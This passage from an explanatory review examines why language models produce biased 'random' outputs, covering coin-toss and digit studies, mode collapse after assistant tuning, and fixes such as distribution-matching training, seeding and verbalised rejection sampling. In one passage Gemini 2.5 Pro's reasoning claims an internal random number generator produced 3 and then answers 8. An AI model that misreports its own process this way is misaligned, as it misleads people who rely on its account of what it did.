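| Grok 4 Fast | 66% | 52% | 64% | 72% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64% | 98% | 66% | 78% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 68% | 74% | 54% | 72% |

GPT 5.1 was close to fair in Chinese but gave the same side 98% of the time in Spanish. Gemini split evenly in Spanish but gave only one answer in Chinese. Fifty tosses are enough to show that the bias changes with the language, but too few to show that either coin was fair, since a result of 54% is compatible with true odds from about 40% to 67%. A model that applied one fixed rule to coins would not behave this way, so the results support the general idea that the bias comes from words.

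The results don't support the prediction that models favour the side customarily named first. In English, at least four of the seven models favoured tails. Claude chose tails in every trial, while Grok, Kimi and Qwen chose it 64% to 68% of the time, which is only borderline evidence of bias for each model alone. In French, where tails is customarily named first, at least five models favoured heads, including Claude with 90%. Claude therefore favoured the side customarily named second in both languages. If the prompts listed the sides in their usual order, a preference for the side named last would fit these results better, and it would match what Qwen and Llama 3 did in the experiment on prompt order.

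Zheng and colleagues nevertheless attribute the bias to the frequency of tokens in training text. Some of their other results make this doubtful. When they replaced the answer labels A, B, C and D with random strings in a task about an imagined clock face, Claude chose "tag_9lifub" 84% of the time. Nobody had written that string before, so it has no frequency, although its individual tokens do. When the labels were the first four Greek letters, Claude chose gamma 86% of the time and Grok chose it 72% of the time. Zheng and colleagues point to the frequent use of gamma in scientific writing. But gamma was the third option, and most of the models also chose the third option, C, when all four options were blank. A preference for the third option would explain both results.

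### Why frequency cannot produce alternation

The habit of switching between heads and tails too often needs a different explanation. Suppose a model gives heads a fixed probability *p* on every toss because the word is common. Two neighbouring tosses then differ with probability

$$P(\text{switch}) = 2p(1-p) \le \tfrac{1}{2}$$

If each toss has a probability *p* = 0.7 of landing on one particular side, the alternation rate is 0.42, compared with 0.5 for a fair coin. A fixed preference for either side therefore makes a list switch less often than a fair coin would, but the lists that models write switch more often.

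Word order might explain the bias better than word frequency does, since repeating "heads or tails" produces an alternating list. But then tails should follow heads more reliably than heads follows tails. After a single toss, this was true of GPT-3.5 (63% against 61%) and Llama 3 (51% against 45%), but the reverse was true of Llama 3.1 (39% against 51%) and Gemma 2 (45% against 57%). GPT-4 switched almost every time, whether the first toss was heads or tails.

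Van Koevering and Kleinberg looked for other sources of alternation in training text. They searched about two million documents for lists of at least ten tosses and found fewer than 20. Thirteen of these came from a statistics question-and-answer site and contained 161 tosses in total. They also counted the letters H and T in six large text collections, where such strings come mostly from computer code and logs. After an H, the next letter was another H between 62% and 81% of the time, so a model that copied these strings would usually repeat heads rather than alternate.

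The models also don't appear to recite memorised lists. When the researchers gave five models the first four or ten tosses of lists the models had produced earlier, the new continuations matched the old ones at 46% to 54% of positions, about what chance would produce. Llama 3's fixed opening of heads, tails, heads, heads is an exception, but it has no obvious source in the text either. Of 54 short toss sequences from the statistics site, 3 began that way, close to the 1 in 16 expected from a fair coin.

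The alternation also persisted when the prompt did not mention coins. In eight versions of the task, including dice, strings of bits and a random walk, all six models switched more than half the time. The rate was highest when the prompt asked them to assign patients to treatment or control, reaching 0.80 for Llama 3.1. Real sequences in clinical discussions on the statistics site had a rate of only 0.33. Van Koevering and Kleinberg suspect that models respond to descriptions of balanced procedures, such as "every other patient". If so, the alternation would still come from training text, but from how it describes randomness rather than from its word frequencies.

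Their case against tokenisation as the cause of the bias is weaker than they suggest. Llama 3.1 sometimes writes two tosses as one token, such as "HT", which could affect how often it alternates. When the researchers blocked these tokens, the alternation rate hardly changed, from 0.62 to 0.64. But with the prompt they used in this test, the model never wrote these tokens even when it could, so blocking them could not have had any effect. They have better evidence from other tests, where the models still alternated too often when each toss was a separate letter or a whole word.

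Finally, Van Koevering and Kleinberg examined the internal activity of four networks, which process text in a series of layers. They trained probes, small classifiers that read information from the activity in a single layer, to predict the next toss. The probes were 63% to 89% accurate at the first layer and about equally accurate at the last. When the researchers instead applied each network's own output step to the intermediate layers, accuracy was mostly near or below chance until the last quarter of the network, where it rose to between 66% and 89%.

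They conclude that the network encodes the next toss in its early layers and expresses it in its later ones. The early encoding is less surprising than it sounds, because the first layer already contains the toss just written, and in a list that alternates 65% of the time, predicting a switch is right 65% of the time. The late rise is more informative, because the later layers turn information about the earlier tosses into a choice between H and T. If alternation came from a built-in preference for one letter, the output step should favour that letter regardless of the previous toss.

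### Which side, and by how much

Word frequency and word order explain a limited part of the bias. They explain well why base models favour heads, why the bias is about as strong in small models as in large ones, and why it remains when the prompt states other odds. They can't explain why models alternate between heads and tails, and they don't predict which side a recent tuned model will favour in a given language.

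Word frequency and word order also don't fully explain the size of the bias. A base model that gives heads 70% has odds of about 2.3 to 1, while a tuned model that gives heads 99% has odds of 99 to 1. Getting from the first to the second requires raising the odds to the power 5.4, which is equivalent to lowering the temperature from 1 to about 0.18. Word frequency and order could still determine which side is more likely, with later training making that side nearly certain. But that can't fully explain Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered tails in every English trial. Exaggerating existing odds doesn't change which side is more likely, so either the base model already favoured tails with that prompt, or later training reversed the order.

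## Does training a model as an assistant make the bias worse?

Base models favour heads by about two to one, while some tuned models give the same side every time. The way developers score answers after pretraining may explain the difference.

### Matching text and earning rewards

In pretraining, every word of the training text adds a penalty to the network's score, and the penalty is larger for words that the network considered improbable. Suppose heads follows "the coin landed on" in a share *q* of the cases, and the model gives it a probability of *p*. The average penalty is

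$$L(p) = -q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$$

which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. If both sides are equally common in the text, a model that gives heads 90% has an average penalty of 1.20, compared with 0.69 for an even split. A model that gives heads 100% would have an infinite penalty as soon as tails came up.

Reward-based training scores whole answers, usually one at a time. If heads earns a reward of $r_H$ and tails earns $r_T$, the average reward is

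$$J(p) = p\,r_H+(1-p)\,r_T$$

Heads and tails are both good answers to a request for a toss, so suppose each earns a reward of 1. The average reward is then 1 whatever the probability *p* of heads, and a model that always answers heads scores as well as a fair coin. If raters prefer heads even slightly, always answering heads scores highest. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) makes the general point that this kind of training treats a language model as a policy for choosing the best action, when it should also be a model of a distribution.

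Rewarding heads and tails equally allows a model to favour one of them, and the way training works can push it to do so. Methods such as REINFORCE sample answers from the model and make the higher-reward ones more likely, so a common answer gets more of these boosts than a rare one. Suppose a model answers heads 60% of the time, tails 30%, and something unusable 10%. If usable answers earn 1 and the rest earn 0, the average reward is 0.9, and both heads and tails beat it by 0.1. The expected boost to each answer's raw score is proportional to its probability times that margin, which is 0.06 for heads and 0.03 for tails, so the model's preference for heads over tails grows even though both earn the same reward.

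Once the unusable answers are nearly gone, luck alone can push the model towards one side, because a side that it rarely gives has few chances to recover. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that, in a simplified setting with several correct answers, training with REINFORCE or GRPO eventually puts all the probability on one correct answer. GRPO is a newer method that compares each answer with others to the same prompt. The proof assumes that training continues forever, so it doesn't show how far a real model will have gone when its developers stop. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, and argues that this is why collapse persists even when developers choose their settings carefully.

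### The penalty for drifting from the base model

Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) writes the combined objective as

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi,\pi_0)$$

Here $\pi$ is the tuned model's distribution over answers, $\pi_0$ is the base model's, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much they differ. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. For a coin, the odds that maximise this objective are

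$$\frac{\pi(\text{heads})}{\pi(\text{tails})}=\frac{\pi_0(\text{heads})}{\pi_0(\text{tails})}\times \exp\!\left(\frac{r_H-r_T}{\beta}\right)$$

With equal rewards, the last factor is 1 and the tuned model should keep the base model's odds. A 70/30 split between heads and tails would stay at 70/30, so the penalty can preserve a bias but not correct it.

The penalty also gives limited protection against small differences in reward. If heads earns 0.1 more than tails, a $\beta$ of 0.1 turns a 70/30 coin into 86/14. With a $\beta$ of 0.02, which Arabi and colleagues used in their own training, heads reaches 99.7%. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives a proof that such a penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer that was possible in the base model keeps some probability. That is correct, but the 0.3% left for tails here is far too low for a fair coin.

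A stronger penalty also keeps the model closer to a base model that suits people's preferences less well, as *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) points out. The paper adds that many studies have found a loss of diversity even with the penalty in place. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) describes a similar trade-off, in which the penalty preserves some variety but lowers accuracy on the training tasks.

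This explanation applies only to training that scores or compares answers. Before that, developers normally train the model to imitate example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. This stage uses the same kind of penalty as pretraining, so the model should reproduce the frequencies in the examples. If the collapse already appears at this stage, rewards can't be the whole cause.

### An early mistake about the cause

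This question has been open since the term "mode collapse" became popular for language models. Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), by a researcher writing as janus, described mode collapse in OpenAI's text-davinci-002. In the original title, janus blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings supply the reward. Janus then learned that OpenAI had not trained the model with RLHF. According to *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, the company had used a different method based on the same human feedback data.

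A reply titled *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* explains that text-davinci-002 was fine-tuned on highly rated samples. It reports more collapse in that model than in one trained with RLHF, and some cases in which RLHF models were less predictable than base models. This is evidence against blaming RLHF in particular. Rewards in general could still be a cause, because keeping only highly rated samples also favours the answers that raters like best.

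The problem also appeared in storytelling. Hamilton (2024), in *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, studied 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models and found that successive versions of GPT-3 became less able to write from different authors' perspectives.

### The same models before and after tuning

The most direct evidence comes from comparing a base model with its tuned version, which *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* does for Qwen3-8B and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The researchers asked each model for a random digit from 0 to 9, with reasoning switched off, and read the probability it assigned to each digit. An even split would give each digit 10%.

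| Model | Most likely digit | Second most likely | Other eight together | Least likely digit | Total variation distance from an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, base | 13.5% | 13.5% | 72.9% | 5.0% | 12 points |
| Qwen3-8B, tuned | 66.2% | 31.3% | 2.6% | under 0.01% | 77 points |
| OLMo 3 7B, base | 13.6% | 13.2% | 73.2% | 5.7% | 11 points |
| OLMo 3 7B, tuned | 69.4% | 15.5% | 15.1% | 0.02% | 65 points |

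Both base models give each of the ten digits a non-negligible probability, though neither distribution is perfectly even. After tuning, two digits have 97% of the probability in Qwen3 and 85% in OLMo 3.

Ansari found more bias after tuning in all 15 pairs of base and tuned models that gave usable answers. For numbers from 1 to 30, the median distance from an even split rose from 20 points before tuning to 74 after.

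In 12 of the 15 pairs, the favourite number also changed. The base version of Gemma 3 4B answered 17 slightly less often than if all the numbers were equally likely, but the tuned version answered 17 almost every time. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B favoured 17, at 18%, but tuning cut that to about 0.03% and raised 15 to 99.3%. Tuning can therefore replace a preference as well as exaggerate it, so a tuned model that always answers tails may come from a base model that favoured heads.

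Jang and colleagues compared base and tuned models on a fair coin, using 200 calls per model. After tuning, the more frequent side's share rose from about 55% to 91% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 61% to 84% in Mistral 7B. The tuned Qwen2.5 7B gave the same side practically every time. The one clear exception was with a 70/30 coin, where the tuned Llama missed the target by only 2 points, compared with 15 for its base version.

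West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the base Llama 3.1 models with four tuned versions at each of two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. For single numbers from 0 to 10, the tuned models' answers were roughly ten or more times as far from uniform as the base models' answers, on a chi-square measure. Both base and tuned models gave 7 most often, but the tuned models did so by a much larger margin. The larger models did worse than the smaller ones, both before and after tuning.

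When the models wrote ten numbers in one answer, three of the four tuned 70B models used the numbers more equally overall than the base model did, because they avoided repeats within a list. The most common result for every tuned model was a list with no repeats, which fair draws would produce only about once in 650 lists. The base models' lists usually contained about three repeats, as fair ones do.

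West and Potts also tested the models in games where predictable players do worse. In a game of hide-and-seek with seven hiding places, the opponent knew the model's probabilities and searched the most likely place. A perfectly random player would escape about 86% of the time. The 70B base model escaped 76% of the time, but Meta's own tuned version escaped only 31% of the time.

### Which stage does the damage?

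The developers of OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3, released a copy of the model after each stage of training. Jang and colleagues measured each copy's average distance from five targets, including the fair coin.

| Training completed | Average distance from the targets |
|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 24 points |
| Imitation of example answers | 32 points |
| Comparison of preferred and rejected answers | 41 points |
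| Rewards for answers that software can check | 44 points |

About two-fifths of the total increase came from imitation, before any stage that compared or scored the model's answers. The tuned Mistral model's average distance also rose, from 20 to 45 points, although its public description mentions supervised fine-tuning but no RLHF. West and Potts found that supervised fine-tuning did some damage, though less than the other three methods they studied.

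So the reward argument probably explains part of the bias, but not where it starts. The early damage may occur because collections of examples often contain only one answer per request, which gives the model little evidence that others would be equally good. The people or models that wrote the examples may also have favoured certain answers. The OLMo results can't separate these explanations, and because each stage builds on the previous one, they don't show what any stage would do alone.

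Extra training doesn't in itself make the bias worse. Qwen2.5-Coder received trillions of additional tokens of ordinary training text, and its average distance was 17 points, slightly better than its base model's 20. The instruction-tuned version of the same base model had an average distance of 54 points.

### Is the comparison fair to tuned models?

Base models often continue a prompt with something other than an answer. They did so in the marble problems of Lovering and colleagues, where tuning also lowered entropy. The digit table has a related weakness, because its percentages cover only the ten digits and exclude anything else the model might have written. A nearly even split among the digits would mean little if the base model rarely gave a digit.

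Ansari measured each model's probability of giving a valid number and then stopping, and excluded models below 10%. The probability was at least 78% for nine of the ten most even base models and 34% for the tenth. Invalid answers therefore don't explain why most of these base models looked so even.

A more serious problem is that the base and tuned models were given different prompts. Ansari gave the base models two worked examples with different answers, which may have encouraged variety, and gave the tuned models none. West and Potts used no examples and still found a large gap, but they adapted the prompt format to each model.

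Jang and colleagues removed this difference by keeping the prompt fixed and changing only the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They calculated how tuning had changed each weight, then added increasing amounts of that change to the base model. In Qwen2.5 7B, the average distance rose from 20 points with none of the change to 46 with all of it, and to 52 with 125% of it. The 26-point rise from none to all of the change is about three-quarters of the gap they found when each model had its own prompt format. Tuning therefore causes most of that gap, at least in this model, and the prompt may account for some of the rest.

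Base models are also poor at random choice. Jang and colleagues compared three base models with tuned versions, and all three base models failed on two uneven five-way choices. Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues note in *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models* (2024) that GPT-2, a base model from 2019, was far from uniform when it continued a sentence about rolling a 20-sided die. Most of the paired comparisons involve models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the size of the effect of assistant training in current commercial models is unknown.

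### Training a model to match the odds

If training can concentrate the probabilities, different training should be able to spread them out again. Zhang and colleagues tried this on tuned versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral. They listed the valid answers $y$ to a prompt $x$, gave each a target probability $p^*$, and minimised

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_y p^*(y\mid x)\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

where $p_\theta$ is the model's probability. This is the pretraining penalty again, applied to all the valid answers to one prompt. Up to 50 training steps, which adjusted less than 0.1% as many numbers as the model contains, were enough. Before training, Llama 2's choice of a number from 1 to 10 was about as unpredictable as an even choice among three numbers. Afterwards it was equivalent to an even choice among 9.9.

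The skill carried over to some new tasks. After training on the ranges 1 to 10 and 1 to 100, Llama 2 also picked numbers almost uniformly from other ranges, such as 1 to 45. Zhang and colleagues then trained models on five kinds of task, such as naming a fruit or a date, and tested each model on a sixth. Answers became more varied on every held-out task, but for fruits and countries they remained much less varied than after direct training.

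When Llama 2 originally invented 1,000 biographies, 966 were about women and 764 set the birth in 1985. After training on the six simpler tasks, those figures fell to 762 and 211, so the biographies were much more varied but still badly unbalanced. The number of women fell to 487 only when the researchers trained the model on balanced biographical details.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) tests whether more examples from the target distribution bring a model's variety closer to the right level. It measures the probability that two draws are the same, which moved closer to the target in all four models tested. This suggests that collapse is avoidable in language models. However, two tosses match 58% of the time with either a 70/30 coin or a 30/70 one, so the measure can't be used to distinguish them.

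Arabi and colleagues used rewards to repair the odds. Simply scoring a group of answers by how well it matches the target doesn't work with GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If all the answers share one score, subtraction leaves zero, and the model learns nothing. They therefore gave answer *i*, with outcome $x_i$, its own reward:

$$A_i = 2\bigl(q(x_i)-\hat p_{-i}(x_i)\bigr)$$

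Here $q(x_i)$ is the outcome's target probability and $\hat p_{-i}(x_i)$ is its share among the other answers in the group. Suppose 64 tosses of a fair coin include 48 heads and 16 tails. For each answer of heads, 47 of the other 63 answers are also heads, so the reward is 2 × (0.5 − 0.746), or −0.49. Each answer of tails gets a reward of +0.52. The same answer is therefore rewarded if the model has been giving it too rarely and penalized if the model has been giving it too often.

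The size of the reward matters for rare outcomes. If the reward depended only on the direction of the error, an outcome with a target of 0.1% would keep gaining probability until it reached about 1.1%.

Arabi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 80 targets from five families of distributions, then tested it on new ones.

| Test | Share of the error that training removed |
|---|---|
| Most of the training targets | 79% |
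| The same families with new parameters | 67% |
| Five new families | 36% |

The first two figures exclude the Zipf distributions, a family with many rare outcomes. The model had clearly learned something general, but much of its skill was specific to the kinds of distribution it was trained on. Even for a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, its probability for heads fell from 67.8% to 4.1%, still about eight times the true value.

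In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the model on survey answers and coloured balls in an urn. This reduced its error by 61% to 72% on a task about book preferences that was not in the training and whose prompts stated the probabilities. When they left the probabilities out of the survey and urn prompts, so that the model had to infer them, training still reduced the error by 56% to 69%.

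Arabi and colleagues also compared their method with supervised training on the target probabilities, which was much like the training Zhang and colleagues used. Supervised training did better on new parameters and slightly worse on new families. But it lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge from 58% to 48%, and on a test of following instructions from 51% to 28%. Their reward-based method left both scores almost unchanged after training on the mathematical distributions, though training on the surveys and urns lowered the knowledge score by 2 points. Zhang and colleagues had found no substantial loss of general ability, perhaps because their training was brief.

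A tuned model may even outperform its base model. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) reports that models trained on a broad collection of tasks with many valid answers matched target distributions better than pretrained models did. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) applies distribution matching to reasoning, to keep several routes to a solution available.

With these methods, a network can learn to produce much more accurate odds. It is less clear whether the improvement would last in a commercial assistant, which developers also train to reason, write code and satisfy users. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* raises this doubt about earlier training methods, including Zhang and colleagues' method. If developers corrected the odds first and then went back to rewarding single answers, the bias could return.

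## Do models know the odds that they fail to produce?

A model that answers heads every time may be wrong about the coin's odds, or it may know them and fail to act on them. Researchers who study AI agents (models that take actions on a user's behalf) call it a knowing–doing gap when a model works out the right action and then takes another. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* applies the term to random sampling. In its experiments, models described the target distribution correctly while reasoning, then drew from a different one.

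### A correct description and a biased draw

The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, asked Qwen3 and Gemini models for one random value per request and made each request in 1,024 independent calls. The models could reason before answering. The researchers mainly asked for a digit from 0 to 9, a number between 0 and 1, or a value from the standard bell curve.

All four models in the main comparison failed on all three targets. The highest p-value, about 2 × 10⁻⁴², came from Gemini 3.0 Pro on the bell curve. Even that implies a large gap, more than 20 percentage points, between the model's cumulative distribution and the target's. For Gemini 2.5 Pro's numbers between 0 and 1, the gap was about 50 points, as large as if the model had always answered 0.5.

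The reasoning usually started well. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had to pick a digit, it wrote that each digit had a probability of 1/10, reported that its internal random number generator had produced a 3, and then answered 8. The network contains no such generator. Google shows only a summary of the model's reasoning, which may partly explain the mismatch.

Qwen3-14B used a more serious method to pick a letter. It squared 1234, took four digits from the middle of the result and converted them to the letter m. This is a real, though outdated, way to produce random-looking numbers, but a model that always starts from 1234 will always get the same letter.

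Gemini 2.5 Pro also described independence correctly but did not produce independent digits. When the prompt included the previous digit, the model wrote in its reasoning that this digit was irrelevant, but its answers still tended to alternate between 7 and the low digits 1 and 2.

Such patterns matter when an opponent can observe them. In another experiment, the researchers told models to act as a security guard who inspects one of four servers on each request. The prompt instructed the guard to choose each server with equal probability, so that an attacker could not exploit a pattern. An attacker who has watched for long enough will attack the server that the guard inspects least. If $p_i$ is the share of inspections that go to server *i*, the attack succeeds with probability

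$$1-\min_i p_i$$

A uniform guard inspects each server 25% of the time and limits the attacker's success rate to 75%, the lowest any guard can achieve. The attacker succeeded 96.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Those last two models each inspected one of the servers in only about one call in a thousand. The prompt had already given them the right policy, so they did not need to work it out.

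### When a description is only a copy

Jang and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-4o, which they call the KNOWS/DOES split. They tried ten prompts on five target distributions. When a prompt simply asked for one draw per call, the draws missed the targets by an average of 52 percentage points. The error was still at least 43 points when the prompt named the model's bias, showed it examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning. It fell to 3 points when the prompt asked for the whole distribution, either as a list of draws or as probabilities.

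The prompts stated the targets, however, so GPT-4o could have described them by copying. Arabi and colleagues give a reason to take this possibility seriously, because their small Qwen2.5 model could name a distribution without knowing how likely each outcome was. It named the right family of distributions and its parameters for at least 90% of the targets in five of six families, but its prompts contained that information. When it had to write out the probability of each outcome in new families, its lists typically missed by 71 points, so they were no better than its draws.

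Jang and colleagues also ran a test in which copying could not help. They had GPT-4o estimate the public's answers to 100 questions from American opinion surveys. Its average error was 22 points when it wrote down the percentages directly, and 46 points when it answered as 100 simulated respondents, each in a separate call. When they repeated some of these calls 50 times, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time for 57% of the respondent-question pairs.

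The errors in GPT-4o's simulated answers do not seem to come from a lack of knowledge about public opinion. If they did, the questions it described badly should also be the ones it simulated badly, but the correlation between the two errors was only 0.008. Even on the 25 questions it described worst, its descriptions had an error of 34 points, compared with 49 for its simulations.

Llama 3.1 70B could recognise tosses that did not match given odds, even though it failed to match the odds in its own tosses. In *Flipping Against All Odds*, it received lists of 100 tosses made by ordinary software and had to judge whether a coin with given odds had produced them. It was good at ruling out the wrong odds. When the lists came from its own tosses, it often rejected the odds that the prompt had specified, and it was usually right to do so because its tosses contained too many ones.

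### Supplying the random number

In a further experiment in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, the prompt contained a random number between 0 and 1, and the model only had to convert it into a draw. One prompt gave Qwen3-32B the number 0.639 and asked for a random choice from red, green, blue, yellow, purple, pink and black. The model divided the range from 0 to 1 into seven equal intervals, one for each colour. With *u* as the supplied number and the colours numbered from 0 to 6, the rule is

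$$k=\lfloor 7u \rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. Here 7 × 0.639 is about 4.47, which rounds down to 4, so the answer is purple. The supplied number is equally likely to fall in any interval, so each colour has a probability of one in seven. For a bell curve, the models found the value that has a share *u* of the curve below it.

The table gives the p-values for Qwen3 models of different sizes, measured in billions of parameters. A value above 0.05 is a pass.

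| Model size | Digits from 0 to 9 | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.00 | 2 × 10⁻²³² |
| 1.7 billion | 0.0002 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁸⁵ |
| 4 billion | 0.23 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 8 billion | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| 14 billion | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 32 billion | 0.23 | 0.78 |

The four largest models have the same p-value for digits, 0.23, almost certainly because they converted the same supplied numbers into the same digits. If so, the p-value reflects luck in the supplied numbers and is not evidence about the models. Without a supplied number, the 8-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter models had p-values below 10⁻²³⁴ on the same task.

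With the supplied number, only one colour is correct, so the model can put all its probability there instead of having to spread it evenly over seven colours. Tuned models are good at this kind of task if they can do the arithmetic.

Outside randomness can also come from the prompt. Jang and colleagues used software to randomly vary the order of the answer options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the respondent's description. This reduced the error of GPT-4o's simulated survey from 46 points to 36. Random changes to spacing and punctuation had almost no effect, so the variation has to be in something that influences the model's answer.

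A supplied random choice helps only if the model uses it. Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, tested this with a game based on a Chinese story about horse racing. Each player has seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7. In every round, both players secretly choose an unused horse, and the faster horse wins a point. If one player chooses at random, each of the other player's horses is equally likely to face any of the seven, so no strategy can beat random play on average.

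Yang's software offered each model a randomly chosen horse in every round. When the prompt stated that random play was the equilibrium, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to accept the offer when playing one another. Against weaker opponents, they often ignored it and exploited the opponent's habits. GPT-4.1 mini and Doubao 1.5 Pro mostly kept to their own plans whatever the prompt said. Each pair of models played only ten tournaments, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that a model can fail to randomise even when software supplies the random choice.

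### Can a model compute its own random numbers?

Ordinary computers are deterministic too, and they get around this with pseudo-random number generators. Such a generator starts from a seed and computes numbers that look random. The researchers behind *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* gave models the code for a simple generator together with a seed, but no way to run the code. The models had to do the arithmetic in their reasoning. For a seed *s*, the generator computes

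$$s' = (1103515245\,s+12345) \bmod 2^{31}$$

where "mod" means the remainder after division. The last digit of the result is the draw. A seed of 1000 gives 1,856,145,921, so the draw is 1.

Qwen3-1.7B got the right digit for 21% of the seeds, Qwen3-4B for 93%, Qwen3-8B for 98% and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 94%. For a bell curve, Gemini's accuracy fell below 5%. The code for a bell curve needs two random numbers, and the first becomes the seed for the second. The second step requires multiplying two numbers of about ten digits each, and the models got the product wrong.

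In this experiment, the models did the arithmetic correctly, but the choice of seeds made their draws too regular to be independent. The seeds in the published examples fit a count from 1000 to 2023. Because the multiplier is odd and 2³¹ is even, moving to the next seed always switches the result between odd and even. Seeds 1000 to 1003, for example, give 1, 8, 3 and 0. Qwen3-8B and Gemini 2.5 Pro had p-values of 1.00 on the digits, so their counts were more uniform than chance would normally produce.

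When the models chose the seed themselves, they favoured certain seeds, so the draws were biased again.

The same weakness can affect models that can run code. Gemini models with a Python tool called a suitable library function, but their draws were still strongly biased. Each call ran in a fresh environment, and the researchers suspect that every environment started from the same seed, which would make even a good generator return the same number each time. When the prompt told the models to seed the generator from the current time, Gemini 3.0 Pro did so reliably and its draws were close to uniform, but the Gemini 2.5 models sometimes left out that line of code. Calls made at almost the same moment could also produce similar draws, so the researchers recommend a sampler that keeps its state between calls.

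### Random strings as seeds

*String Seed of Thought* (2025) introduced a prompt that has a model generate its own seed. The model writes a random string in its reasoning and then converts it into an outcome by a fixed rule. Highly capable models came close to the target distributions with this method, and longer reasoning made their strings more random.

This seems to conflict with the finding that models choose biased seeds, but the length of the string may explain the difference. A seed such as 42 takes only one or two lopsided choices, while a long string combines many. Suppose a model writes *k* letters, each independently H with probability *p* and otherwise T, and answers "heads" if the number of Ts is even. The probability of heads is

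$$P(\text{heads})=\tfrac12\left(1+(2p-1)^k\right)$$

If *p* is 90%, a single letter gives heads 90% of the time, ten letters give 55% and 20 letters give 51%, because the small amount of chance in each letter adds up. If *p* is 99%, 20 letters still give heads 83% of the time, so a model with very concentrated probabilities needs a much longer string. This is only an illustration, since the letters a real model writes are not independent, but it suggests why ordinary reasoning does not help in the same way. The wording of the reasoning may vary from call to call, but unless a rule ties the answer to that variation, the model can still end with the number it gives most often.

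### Why a biased choice can improve the odds

*Flipping Against All Odds* combines outside randomness with a choice by the model. Its method, verbalised rejection sampling, puts a standard statistical technique into words:

1. Ordinary software tosses a fair coin, which gives 0 or 1.
2. The prompt describes the target odds, the fair coin and the result, and the model decides whether to accept the result.
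3. If the model accepts, the result counts as a draw. If it rejects, the software tosses again.

Suppose the target is 30% ones. A fair coin produces too many ones, so the model should keep every 0 but only some of the 1s. If *P* is the target distribution and *Q* is the distribution of the software's coin, the correct probability of accepting a result *x* is

$$A(x)=\frac{P(x)}{M\,Q(x)},\qquad M=\max_x \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

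Here *M* is 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, so the model should always accept a 0 and should accept a 1 with a probability of 0.3/0.7, or about 43%. From 100 zeros and 100 ones, it would keep all the zeros and about 43 ones, so ones would make up about 30% of the 143 values it kept.

The researchers tested Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4.1 nano, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5 72B on 101 target odds from 0% to 100%, with 100 draws for each. When drawing directly, all four missed the target by an average of 20 to 21 points. Verbalised rejection sampling reduced the error in all four, usually by more than half. Llama's average error fell to 6 points, compared with about 3 points for a perfect sampler limited to 100 draws. Asking for longer reasoning, up to 500 words, did not reliably improve the direct draws.

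The improvement is surprising because accepting 43% of the ones is itself a toss of a weighted coin. To see whether Llama was simply better at this kind of toss, the researchers always proposed a 1 and recorded how often the model accepted it. Its acceptance rates were off by 12 points on average, a smaller error than in its direct draws. Part of that improvement was accidental, because the model usually left *M* out of its calculation. When the prompt told it to include *M*, the error rose to 18 points, nearly as bad as drawing directly. With the same instruction, the full method had an error of 7 points.

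The algorithm itself must therefore reduce the effect of the model's bias. Let *a* be the correct probability of accepting the rarer outcome, and let the model accept it with probability *ã* = *a* + *e*, where *e* is the model's error. If the model always accepts the commoner outcome, as it should, the rarer one makes up a share *ã*/(1 + *ã*) of the final draws. The error in that share is

$$\frac{\tilde a}{1+\tilde a}-\frac{a}{1+a}=\frac{e}{(1+a)(1+\tilde a)}$$

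The denominator is never less than 1, so the final error is never larger than the error in the model's choice. In the example, a model that accepts 63% of the ones instead of 43%, an error of 20 points, ends up with 39% ones instead of 30%, an error of 9 points.

The paper proves a more general bound, which guarantees an improvement only if the model's bias is small enough. The formula above doesn't require a small bias, but it assumes that the first step uses a fair coin and that the model always accepts the more common outcome. Llama came close to meeting the second assumption.

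The amount of randomness that comes from outside the model depends on the target. For a fair coin, the correct decision is to accept every result, so all the randomness comes from the software. For an outcome with a probability of 1%, the denominator is close to 1 and the method hardly reduces the model's error. A good result on a fair coin therefore shows only that the model correctly accepts the software's tosses.

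### Learning the odds from examples

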